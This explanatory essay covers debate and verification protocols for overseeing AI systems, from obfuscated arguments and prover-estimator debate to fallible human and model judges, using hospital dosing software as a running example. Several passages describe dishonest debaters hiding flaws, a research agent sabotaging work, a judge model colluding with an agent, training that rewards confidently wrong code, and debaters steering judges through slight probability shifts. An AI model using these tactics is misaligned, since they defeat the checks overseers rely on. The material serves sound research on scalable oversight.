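The theorem that debate lets a weak judge decide every problem in PSPACE assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. To refute a false claim that every patient has a safe dose, a debater must name a patient who has none. With 1,000 patients, 50 doses and 20 pumps, it can try every combination. But if a patient record contains 60 yes-or-no details, there are more than a billion billion possible records, and the debater may have no better method than to try them one by one. A debater with unlimited power would still find a record with no safe dose, but a real AI system might never find one, even with good reason to believe that it exists.

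The theorem therefore shows that a truthful debater can win, but not that it can do so with limited computing power. Later protocols limit the computation the debater needs, but each either makes the argument longer or accepts fewer kinds of argument.

### A flaw that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on experiments in which people debated physics questions, such as ones about icebergs or a ball on a string, before human judges. In the structured version, a debater supports an answer with a few subclaims and the opponent disputes one of them. The debaters then argue about that subclaim in the same way, and continue until they reach one the judge can decide directly. The judge therefore follows only one path through an argument that may be far too long to read.

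Barnes and Christiano solved some of the problems they met. For example, dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the rules now let the opponent question a copy of the debater that has not seen the rest of the debate. (With human debaters, a teammate who had read only the earlier part replaced the copy.) But Barnes and Christiano found no solution to obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false answer that contain only a few flaws, in places that neither debater can identify.

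A small example from logic shows how to build one. In logic, "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false statement F. It picks a statement A that nobody can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false. It then makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together these claims imply F. Because F is false, exactly one of them is wrong, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. An opponent who knows that F is false therefore knows that one claim is wrong, but has to work out whether A is true to say which.

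The debater can defend each of the two claims in the same way, with a new unsettled statement each time. Every round doubles the number of claims, and exactly one of them is still false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and an opponent who picks one at random has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the false one.

Prime numbers are a more natural example. A computer can tell that a number is not prime without finding its factors. By a theorem of Pierre de Fermat, if 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation does not reveal its factors, 7 and 13. Nobody knows a feasible way to factor the product of two random primes with hundreds of digits each. A dishonest debater can claim that such a product is prime, divide the smaller numbers into 100 intervals, and claim that none of the intervals contains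 a factor. Both debaters can run Fermat's test and know that this is false. But an opponent who could always name an interval that contains a factor, then a smaller part of it that does, and so on, could factor the number.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this argument would be a problem, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. They were more worried about physics, where honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. As far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. One honest argument reached about 30 steps before they had written out half of it. The largest disagreement about a final step was between probabilities of nearly 100 per cent and 96 per cent, and a judge without expertise can rarely be certain enough to choose between them.

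In both cases, one debater tells the judge that the argument is sound and the other says that it contains a flaw somewhere. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost certainly correct even if it is not. The judge must therefore either trust such arguments and accept false claims, or distrust them and reject many true ones.

This evidence is informal, and according to the discussion under the post, nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we may be able to trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw in it when its conclusion is false. The argument must either be small or be robust enough that only many flaws could make its conclusion false.

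### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid obfuscation by requiring a complete argument. The simplest version of their protocol has three steps:

1. The first debater carries out a computation that people could check step by step, and writes out every step. Where the computation calls for a human judgment, the debater predicts it.
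2. The second debater points to a step that it considers wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, which takes at most one human judgment.

The judge's task is much the same as in the protocol for circuits, where it checked a single gate, but this theorem also limits the debaters' work. Each step is simple enough to check on its own, so an honest opponent can check the steps in order and stop at the first error. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater's work is roughly proportional to T log T, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments does not grow with T.

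The judge may still need many human judgments if those judgments are uncertain. In that case, the first debater writes down probabilities, and the judge settles a disputed one by sampling many judgments. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, restate this version with its constants, which imply millions of samples even when errors in the judgments shift the probability of the final result by at most their own size. Far fewer may be enough in practice.

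The greater difficulty is the length of the argument. A 2024 post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, considers an AI system that has learned shortcuts which people cannot check directly. Suppose it solves a problem in 10,000 such steps, and justifying each one to a person takes another 10,000. The full argument then has 100 million steps. A two-stage debate would be much shorter. The first debater lists its 10,000 shortcuts, the opponent disputes one, and the first debater justifies only that one, for a total of 20,000 steps. But the opponent now has to know which shortcut gave a wrong answer, so obfuscated arguments are possible again.

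The post suggests a way for the opponent to test whether the first debater can answer the questions on which its argument depends. In the factoring example, the opponent multiplies two secret primes and asks a fresh copy of the debater whether a certain interval contains a factor of the product. If the copy answers no when the opponent knows there is one, the opponent has shown that the debater falsely claimed to know the answers. The test works only if the opponent can produce questions together with their answers and the copy cannot tell these questions from the real ones. The post gives a counterexample, a kind of cryptographic puzzle for which producing even one puzzle together with its solution is hard.

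For the hospital, a complete argument would explain why every part of the 10,000-line change works, in steps that a programmer or pharmacist could check. An AI system might be able to write such an argument if the code has a simple structure. But if the argument has to go through the possible patient records one by one, no system could finish it.

### Asking for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to debates that follow a single path, but the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The version of July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem of the first preprint. The protocol has a prover, Alice, and an estimator, Bob:

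1. Alice divides the main claim into subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim for further debate and states whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that subclaim. At the end, a human judgment replaces Bob's estimate.

Bob's estimates for the subclaims imply a probability for the claim they support. Alice scores points by correctly predicting how this implied probability differs from the one Bob gave for the same claim in the previous round. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise each round, so an honest Alice still has a net gain if Bob lies at first and she exposes the lie only at the end.

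Suppose Alice defends a false claim with 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each subclaim a 99 per cent chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point. If Alice hides the flaw among another 100 subclaims in the next round, the error shrinks to about one in 10,000. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from obfuscation, even though Bob never finds the flaw.

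But an honest Alice can struggle with the same kind of argument. Suppose all 100 subclaims are true and the main claim needs every one of them. A dishonest Bob can pretend that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Bob's estimate for each subclaim is again 99 per cent, which is nearly right, but if one subclaim were false, the main claim would certainly be false too. Alice can expose an error of only one percentage point on any one subclaim, even though Bob is completely wrong about the main claim.

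Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such arguments with a stability condition. A step in an argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim can change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε. For 100 subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 100, since errors of one percentage point each can make a true conclusion look certainly false. If the conclusion needs only a majority of the subclaims to be true, and two thirds of them are, ρ is 4.

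The first preprint's error came from its definition of stability, which limited errors in conditional probabilities, the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to others. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, the chance that each subclaim is true on its own. The difference matters when errors are correlated. In Bob's false account, each subclaim on its own is 99 per cent likely to be true, but if the first 99 are true, the last is certainly false. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who co-wrote the paper, found and fixed the mistake.

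If Alice has only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim. If the claim is false, an honest Bob can still win on average, whether or not the argument is stable. A lack of stability therefore weakens completeness but not soundness. The hospital might reject a good change to its software, but it would not have to accept a larger number of dangerous ones.

The guarantee has other limits. The theorem's bound on Bob's computing work grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each step. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and has 90 digits for 99, so each step can have only a few subclaims. The guarantee also holds on average over a range of questions, not for each one. It assumes that Bob has adapted to a fixed Alice, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times in training for every update to Alice.

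The proof that a suitable Bob exists describes a procedure that would construct it. Nobody can run this procedure in practice, because it needs the true answers at each stage. The theorem therefore shows that obfuscation does not force Bob to use vastly more computing power than Alice, but experiments are needed to find out whether training produces such a Bob.

### Rejecting sensitive arguments

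Four of the same researchers then designed a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice divides a claim into subclaims and states which of them are true. If Bob shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that subclaim. A human judge decides the last subclaim.

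Their example is an AI system that does social science research and has to defend a statistical assumption. Everyone agrees that the assumption is justified if a majority of the relevant published papers are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice claims that 66 of them are correct and support the assumption. If the assumption is not justified, at most 49 do, so Alice has lied about at least 17. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a 1/4 chance of catching a lie, without knowing which papers are bad.

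If Alice instead claims that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a lie about one paper could reverse the conclusion. A random check would have only a 2 per cent chance of catching the lie, and Bob would have to check all 50 papers to be certain. The protocol spares him this by making Alice lose for relying on such a narrow majority. Li and colleagues consider this a natural rule for questions that depend on imprecise human judgments, because a conclusion that one wrong judgment could reverse deserves suspicion.

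The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the theory of how many queries an algorithm needs. Each subclaim gets a weight, chosen so that every set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight of all the subclaims that meets this condition. If Bob picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one whenever the conclusion is false.

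When 66 of 99 papers support the conclusion, it takes 17 errors to reverse it, so each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17. The weights add up to 66/17, or about 3.9, which Li and colleagues round to 4. The stability condition has the same number, and the two conditions are equivalent.

The weights can differ. Suppose the assumption also requires that one data set is authentic. An error in this subclaim alone reverses the conclusion, so it gets a weight of 1, and the total rises to about 4.9. Bob then checks the data set about one time in five. Chen and colleagues would call this argument fragile, because one wrong answer among 100 can change the result and their robustness condition gives every answer the same weight. The new protocol can accept it because everyone can see which subclaim is the weak point.

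Each paper may itself need an argument. If the debate has three levels and ρ is 4 at each, Bob keeps following a false claim with a probability of at least 1/4 per level. A single run, which needs only one human judgment, therefore catches a false main claim with a probability of at least 1/64. The number of runs needed is on the order of 4³ = 64, even though an argument with 99 subclaims per step has 99³ = 970,299 paths. Running the debate 64 times would catch a false main claim with a probability of about 63 per cent, and 293 runs would raise this to 99 per cent.

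The computation required still grows exponentially with depth. At ten levels, the factor is 4¹⁰, which is more than a million. The protocol makes long arguments feasible only if they are shallow or ρ is close to 1.

The protocol has a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate. It applies to every individual question, and following the rules honestly is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Alice must be able to answer every subclaim that comes up, but Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims. People must also be able to check that Alice's answers to the subclaims, if they are right, settle the main claim. Even a debater who is honest about the question under debate can still choose which true claims to present and so influence what the judge believes about other matters, as Holland and colleagues point out.

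### The lower bound

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better under the same conditions. Suppose an argument has d levels with a sensitivity of at least ρ at each step, and a checker asks at most m questions about human judgments. Then some other possible set of human answers reverses the conclusion but changes the probability that the checker accepts it by at most m/ρᵈ. A checker with an error rate of at most e in both cases must therefore ask at least (1 − 2e)ρᵈ questions.

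With a sensitivity of 4 at each of three levels and an error rate of 1 per cent, the minimum is 63 questions. If every step instead requires at least 50 of its 99 subclaims to be true, the minimum rises to 122,500.

The reason is the same as in the example of a single prover and 10,000 yes-or-no answers. Alice can make the same statements in both cases, so the checker has to ask about an answer that differs. If 50 of 99 papers support the assumption and the checker can ask about five, at least one of the 50 has at most a 10 per cent chance of being chosen.

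The theorem assumes that the checker can learn about human judgment only by asking questions, as with an oracle, and that every final subclaim needs a different question. The checker is the judge together with an honest Bob, so Bob's predictions of human answers also count as questions. Doubly-efficient debate does not contradict the theorem, because Bob has to go through the whole written argument first, even if the judge gives only one verdict.

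The minimum number of questions is a structural limit for a given argument and a verifier with this kind of access. Whether that minimum prevents verification depends on the budget. A hospital could pay for 63 judgments but probably not for 122,500, at least not for every software change. Alice may also find a less sensitive argument for the same claim, which the same verifier could check with fewer judgments.

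Knowing more about how human judgment works could also reduce the number of judgments needed. Suppose a pharmacist has to say which of 1,000 possible doses, from 0.01 to 10 milligrams, are toxic for a patient. If the answers could follow any pattern, the pharmacist would have to judge each dose separately. But if a dose is not toxic, smaller doses of the same drug normally aren't either, so one verdict that 10 milligrams is not toxic would settle all 1,000 cases. The lower bound assumes an arbitrary oracle, so it does not apply to a verifier that can rely on this pattern.

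Chen and colleagues' protocol for oracles that are low-degree polynomials escapes the bound in the same way. Li and colleagues think it implausible that the methods behind IP = PSPACE could work for human judgment, since this would require something like reading the code that implements that judgment. They leave open whether a weaker assumption would help, or whether Bob could exploit the limits on Alice's computing power. A model trained to predict a pharmacist's verdicts has code that people can read, but a proof about the model would hold for the pharmacist only as far as the predictions are correct. Any pattern a verifier relies on must hold in unusual cases too, because training a system against that verifier could push the system towards the exceptions.

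### Stable and unstable arguments for the dosing software

The AI system that wrote the hospital's change could defend it with several arguments, which differ greatly in sensitivity:

| Argument | Errors needed to reverse the conclusion | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 lines are sound | 1 | 10,000 |
| A final line limits every dose, on three conditions | 1 | 3 |
| At least two of three separate programs compute the right dose | 2 | 1.5 |
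| 66 of 99 clinical studies support the dosing protocol | 17 | about 4 |

The first argument depends on every line. Grouping the lines into 100 blocks of 100 does not help, because the sensitivity is 100 at each of the two levels, and 100 × 100 is again 10,000. Bob would have to check about as many lines as a reviewer who reads the whole change. A system could also hide the faulty rounding step in this kind of argument.

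The second argument also fails if any of its conditions fails, but Bob can check all three: the line is worded correctly, nothing bypasses it, and nothing alters it. An argument that depends on every step is therefore acceptable in debate if it is short. But the claim that the second argument supports is too narrow to rule out the rounding error.

In the third argument, redundancy makes patients safer if the three programs fail independently, but it makes the argument easier to check only if there is a short way to show that each program is reliable. The argument looks the most stable because if two of the three programs are faulty, Bob picks a faulty one with probability 2/3. But Alice then has to show that the program Bob picked always computes the right dose. If this again depends on each of 10,000 lines, the total sensitivity is 1.5 × 10,000 = 15,000, which is worse than for a single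 program.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that in a debate about code, Alice should supply enough tests to show that the code probably behaves as intended, even if no single test is convincing. This works well for a claim such as "at least 99 per cent of ordinary records get the right dose", because the claim is false only if many doses are wrong. It does not work for the claim that no record ever gets an overdose. If the rounding step affects one record in 1,000, a random sample of 400 records will miss it about two times in three.

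Sensitive arguments can still work in an ordinary debate if Bob finds the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate about a proposed code change in which the reviewing debater claims that a function returns a wrong value, traces the error to a library, and then to the version of that library on the production system. A person can quickly check which version is installed. The hospital could run such a debate about the pump's two software versions.

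The fourth argument is stable because it rests on many studies, but it concerns whether the dosing protocol suits patients, not whether the code follows it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for claims that depend on every detail and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. The hospital could require a proof that every dose is within 5 per cent of what the protocol prescribes, and a debate about the clinical studies behind the protocol.

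In that debate, a person would still have to judge whether a particular study is sound. Li and colleagues assume that these final judgments are always correct. If the judge wrongly rejected one true subclaim in 20, an honest Alice would almost certainly lose at least one of the 293 runs.

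## Allowing for judges who make mistakes

The theorems about debate assume that the final judgments are right. In practice these judgments come from people, or from language models that imitate people, and both make mistakes. The harm from a mistake depends largely on whether another judge would make it too.

Suppose a pharmacist wrongly rejects one true subclaim in 20, and a debate needs 293 runs. If the mistakes are random, a second pharmacist who looks at the same subclaim will probably get it right. A majority vote among nine pharmacists is wrong about once in 30,000 votes, so an honest debater has about a 1 per cent chance of losing any of the 293 runs. Random error is therefore a budget limit, because the vote works but needs nine times as many judgments.

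Now suppose that every pharmacist gets the same subclaims wrong, perhaps because they all learned from a dosing table with a misprint. All nine would give the same wrong answer, and so would ninety, because repetition does not reduce systematic error. If the judges share even a fifth of their mistakes, adding more judges cannot bring the error rate below 1 per cent.

### Training against a fallible judge

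Systematic error does more damage when developers train a system on the judge's verdicts. Suppose a judge errs at random, approving 95 per cent of correct outputs and 5 per cent of wrong ones. Correct outputs then receive an average reward of 0.95 and wrong ones 0.05. Training still favours correct outputs, although the signal is noisier.

But suppose the judge approves one kind of wrong output, such as faulty code with a long, confident explanation, 99 per cent of the time. At first there may be only one such output for every 1,000 right ones. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the share of each kind of output by a factor proportional to its average reward. The faulty kind then grows by about 4 per cent relative to the right outputs in each round, and after about 170 rounds it is as common as they are. This can happen without the system intending to deceive anyone.

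Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, rely on the same distinction. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their sketch, from the UK AI Security Institute, considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The company trains the agent through debate and keeps training it while it works. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors in the judgments to average out over training, so they worry only about systematic errors.

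People are too slow to judge every training debate, so a model that imitates human judges decides who wins. The safety case therefore assumes that human judgments don't depart too far from the truth in any systematic way, and that the model doesn't depart too far from human judgments. These errors can add up, so if people systematically misjudge 2 per cent of subclaims and the model wrongly predicts their judgment on another 3 per cent, up to 5 per cent of the verdicts are wrong.

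Neither assumption is easy to support. In mathematics, developers can run trial debates and compare the verdicts with known answers, but judges who do well there may do worse elsewhere. Where nobody knows the right answers, developers can test only for biases they already know about. It is also unclear how low the systematic error has to be. The model that imitates the human judges might deliberately misrepresent their judgment, perhaps in collusion with the agent. Developers could try to show that it cannot do this, but a capable judge model might be able to. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the safety case, and they do not consider the whole argument strong with current techniques.

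They also propose that the company should use a research paper from the agent only if it passes several debates in a row. This guards against random errors, but a paper whose flaw lies in a systematic blind spot could pass every debate. The sketch therefore assumes that every remaining error does as much harm as possible, and it covers only settings in which serious harm would take many bad actions. It doesn't cover a dosing pump, because a single overdose can kill.

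### Resampling until something passes

A judge's mistakes also limit what a hospital can gain by asking the AI system to try again. Suppose 20 per cent of the system's outputs are right, and the judge passes all of these and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. Of 100 outputs, it passes 20 right ones and 8 wrong ones, so 20 of the 28 accepted outputs, or 71 per cent, are right.

If the system keeps producing outputs until one passes, the figure is still 71 per cent. More attempts make it more likely that something passes: the chance is 28 per cent with one attempt and 96 per cent with ten. But each attempt has the same 20 per cent chance of yielding an accepted right output and 8 per cent chance of yielding an accepted wrong one. In general, if a share p of the outputs is right and the verifier accepts all of these and a share f of the wrong ones, the share of accepted outputs that are right is

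p / (p + (1 − p)f).

The share of accepted outputs that are right is 100 per cent only if the false-positive rate, f, is 0 or every output is right. If p, the share of all outputs that are right, is 20 per cent, f must be at most about 0.25 per cent for 99 per cent of accepted outputs to be right.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan derived this limit and measured it on short programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They used the original tests from two standard sets of tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the verifier, then ran much larger sets of hidden tests to find which of the accepted programs were correct. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

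Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the original tests and failed the hidden ones. For several of these models, the accepted programs were right less often than a single attempt by a stronger model, GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could close the gap. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote code that also cut off everything after the decimal point, which in dosing software would turn 2.5 milligrams into 2. The code passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

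The calculation with 71 per cent assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed. In practice, easy tasks pass early and hard ones remain, so programs accepted later are less likely to be right. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with figures for the model Llama 3.1 8B. It solved easy tasks, which made up 58 per cent of the total, 87 per cent of the time, and hard tasks 13 per cent of the time. The tests accepted a quarter of the wrong programs. From these figures, about 84 per cent of the programs accepted on the first attempt are right. The share drops to 58 per cent on the second attempt and 42 per cent on the third, and keeps falling towards 37 per cent, the figure for hard tasks alone.

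More attempts can therefore do harm even if they are free. When the harm from accepting a wrong program was four times the benefit of accepting a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison. When the harm was large enough, it was best not to use the model at all. Newer models solve far more of these tasks on the first attempt, but the formula applies to any system and any verifier that accepts some wrong outputs.

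Better tests raise the limit, and a proof checker such as Lean removes it for claims that people can state formally. The limit is therefore contingent, but resampling alone cannot overcome it. Training on the verifier's verdicts can make the problem worse by raising f.

### Using models as judges

Language models can judge far more outputs than people can, but *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) explains that the models' errors are partly systematic. A model's verdict can depend on how the instructions are worded, which answer comes first, or what knowledge the model happens to have.

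If the hospital knows a judge's error rates, it can correct an average for them. The verifier in the example passes 28 per cent of outputs. Let p be the unknown share of right outputs. Since the verifier passes all right outputs and 10 per cent of wrong ones, p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.28, which gives p = 0.2. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* builds such error rates into its estimates and lets them vary between kinds of output. This helps to estimate the AI system's average quality, but it does not help a reviewer deciding about one change, because the correction does not identify which 8 of every 28 accepted outputs are wrong.

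Even for averages, establishing the judge's error rates requires human verdicts. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (ICLR 2025) examines the use of a few reliable human labels to correct a large number of model judgments. It proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, and the savings in its experiments were smaller still.

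A simple case suggests why. Suppose a judge answers the same yes-or-no questions as the model and marks the model wrong whenever their answers differ. When they differ, exactly one of them is right. If the judge is right no more often than the model, at least half of its "wrong" marks are mistakes. These marks contain some information, but not enough to replace most of the human labels.

With unlimited model judgments, the standard method of correction still needs a share 1 − r² of the original human labels, where r is the correlation between the judge's marks and the truth. If the judge and the model are each right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, r² is about 0.26, so a hospital that would have needed 1,000 human labels still needs about 740.

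This limit depends on the judge's accuracy relative to the model's, so it is structural only while the judge is no more accurate than the model. But nobody has a stronger judge for the most capable model of the day, unless people or tools supply one. The theorem concerns the number of labels needed to measure a model's average accuracy, and it does not prevent a weak verifier from checking a proof.

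### When the judge knows what the model thinks

In 2023 and 2024, several groups tested debate with human or model judges. They usually compared it with consultancy, in which a single AI system or person argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. In most of these experiments, the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) both found that judges were more accurate with debate. Michael's group traced many of the errors in consultancy to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. In Khan's experiments, stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often.

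Debate had a large advantage in these experiments because the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Buhl and colleagues note that the benefit had not carried over to tasks where the judge had much the same information as the debaters. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models as judges and tested many kinds of task. They also let the consultant choose its own answer, which is closer to how people use AI systems. Debate had no consistent advantage over this "open consultancy", because it helped when the model's preferred answer was wrong but hurt when that answer was right.

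A judge who always believes the consultant scores 50 per cent if the consultant is wrong half the time. But a real model might be right 75 per cent of the time, and a judge who always believed it would then score 75 per cent without checking anything. An oversight method has to beat that higher baseline to be worth the effort.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two experiments with this harder baseline. In one, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions with two possible answers, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the artificial language Lojban. They recorded a first guess, questioned a GPT-3.5 model for as long as they liked, and answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Its answers were right for exactly three of each person's four questions. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for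 both possible answers before questioning it.

Participants were right 55 per cent of the time on their own and 71 per cent after talking to the model, significantly below the 75 per cent they would have scored by copying its answers. Those who had read arguments for both sides scored 73 per cent and the others 69 per cent, so the arguments produced no significant overall benefit. They did help when the model was wrong, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis in advance, so the result needs confirmation.

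People corrected the model in 72 conversations. In 40 of these, they caught it contradicting itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. In another 20, the model argued for the right answer this time. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions will not work against a model that tells a consistent false story.

The other experiment gave people more time and better resources. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers gave a first estimate, read an answer and argument from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4's answers were right 75 per cent of the time. Half the freelancers also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to test its answer. They scored 73 per cent, and those without the list scored 74 per cent.

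Research made both groups more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Participants may have found support for some of the model's claims and taken this as support for its conclusion. The researchers offered the last 39 freelancers a bonus of $15 for each right answer, but their confidence in wrong answers still rose. Ten other people worked without AI and averaged 73 per cent. Two of them scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and two scored lower than nearly all of the 106. A group of ten is too small to show that people check better when they have not seen the answer, but the spread in scores suggests that individual ability matters a lot.

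These results also change how to read Anthropic's 2022 experiments, in which people working with a model did better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, participants did worse when they exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. The gains may have come partly from people who answered when they knew the answer and otherwise copied the model, which works only while people know things the model does not.

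The hospital's reviewer is in much the same position as these participants. By submitting its code, the AI system already implies that the code is safe, and most earlier submissions were probably safe. A reviewer who sees a few tests pass may become more confident for the same poor reason as the freelancers.

### Counting the reviewer's own slips

Chen and colleagues' protocols treat human judgments as the standard of correctness. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, instead make the person the verifier and allow for mistakes. The person challenges an AI system's claim through a series of small checks, rejecting it if any check fails and accepting it once enough have passed.

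Suppose a false claim passes each check with probability at most one half, whatever the AI system says, and a true claim passes with probability at least 98 per cent. A true claim can fail because the system's reply is unclear or the person makes a mistake. If a claim must pass all seven checks, a false one has at most a 0.8 per cent chance of acceptance, and a true one has at least an 87 per cent chance. If fatigue lowers the 98 per cent to 90, the 87 per cent falls to 48. More checks make false acceptance rarer, but they also give an honest system more chances to fail.

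Smaller checks can help if they are much easier to carry out. For example, a reviewer may want to know whether a large table of numbers C is the product of two others, A and B. The reviewer can pick a random list r of zeros and ones, multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and compare this with C times r, which avoids multiplying A by B. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. Five such checks miss an error at most about 3 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that these five checks can meet their targets for both kinds of error when a full multiplication with the same total effort cannot. They assumed the figures for mental effort rather than measuring them.

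The simulations used language models in place of people, on difficult exam questions. The answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others. The verifier rejected most of the wrong answers that the researchers told the other model to defend.

The guarantee depends on knowing how likely each check is to expose a false claim. A question such as "Can you explain this function?" may be useful, but it does not count as evidence, because nobody knows how often a false claim would go undetected. Splitting an argument into steps also creates new errors. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by William Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges found some invalid arguments but disagreed widely about individual steps, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

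### Misleading a judge with true statements

A system can influence a judge without making a false statement. It might report that the new dosing code gave the right dose in 9,990 of 10,000 test cases, or that it gave the wrong dose in 10. The two statements are equivalent, but the reviewer may react differently to them.

Holland and colleagues calculate how much of this the rules of a debate allow. In doubly-efficient debate, the first debater does not lose if the probabilities it states are slightly off. It can adjust them within this tolerance to convey information about a question the judge has not asked. Each adjustment reveals very little, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The debater can do this and still win a debate that ends in the right verdict.

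A partial remedy is to let the opponent compare many rounds at once and object if the deviations persistently lean in one direction. This requires more work from the verifier and limits only the strategy studied. The result is also purely theoretical. It measures how much information the transcript contains but leaves open whether a person would notice it or change their mind because of it.

Some evidence suggests that fluent arguments mislead people. In a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, explanations from language models made people faster at checking facts but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers. This is a reason for the hospital to limit what the reviewer reads. To check whether a particular line can be bypassed, the reviewer may do better with a list of every command that reaches the pump than with an essay about the quality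 of the code.

### Reducing the errors

Judges make some errors because an answer is too hard to follow. Developers can train a system to write answers that a weaker verifier can check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues did so in 2024, and Zhang and colleagues report that the solutions also became easier to check for people with limited time. *Self-Proving Models* (Amit and others, 2025) trains a model to convince a fixed, hand-written verifier. The verifier sends the model queries about each answer and must reject false claims from any prover, including one that has learned to exploit it. This last requirement matters because, if a weak verifier has blind spots, training against it can make answers easier to accept without making them easier to check.

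AI critics deal with errors of attention. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. But a critic has to draw attention to the right things. In the study with freelancers, experts thought only about 40 per cent of GPT-4's suggested research questions were likely to help a non-expert, which may explain why the list of questions didn't help. Recchia and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which language models often failed to show what was wrong with subtly faulty programs, even for problems they could solve themselves.

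Deference is harder to reduce. Arguments for both sides seemed to help when the model was wrong, but bonus payments made no clear difference. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that "cognitive forcing", or designing software so that people must think before accepting its advice, reduces overreliance more than explanations do. However, participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments had to commit to an estimate before seeing the model's answer or talking to it, and many still accepted its mistakes. Hiding the answer throughout the review might work better, but reviewers can often guess it.

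Additional judges help to the extent that they make different mistakes. In the example in which 71 per cent of accepted outputs are right, suppose a second verifier also passes every right output and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. If its errors are independent of the first verifier's, only 1 per cent of wrong outputs pass both, and 96 per cent of accepted outputs are right. If half of the wrong outputs that pass the first verifier also pass the second, 83 per cent of accepted outputs are right. If all of them do, the figure remains 71 per cent. Using models from different companies may not be enough to make the errors independent. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which tested a single family of models, notes that earlier research reports biases in the same direction across families. A pharmacist and a program that runs test cases are probably less likely to make the same mistakes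 than two language models are.

Buhl and colleagues suggest allowing debaters to block questions on which people are likely to be systematically wrong. This would prevent some wrong verdicts but leave some questions undecided. It also requires someone to know where people are biased.

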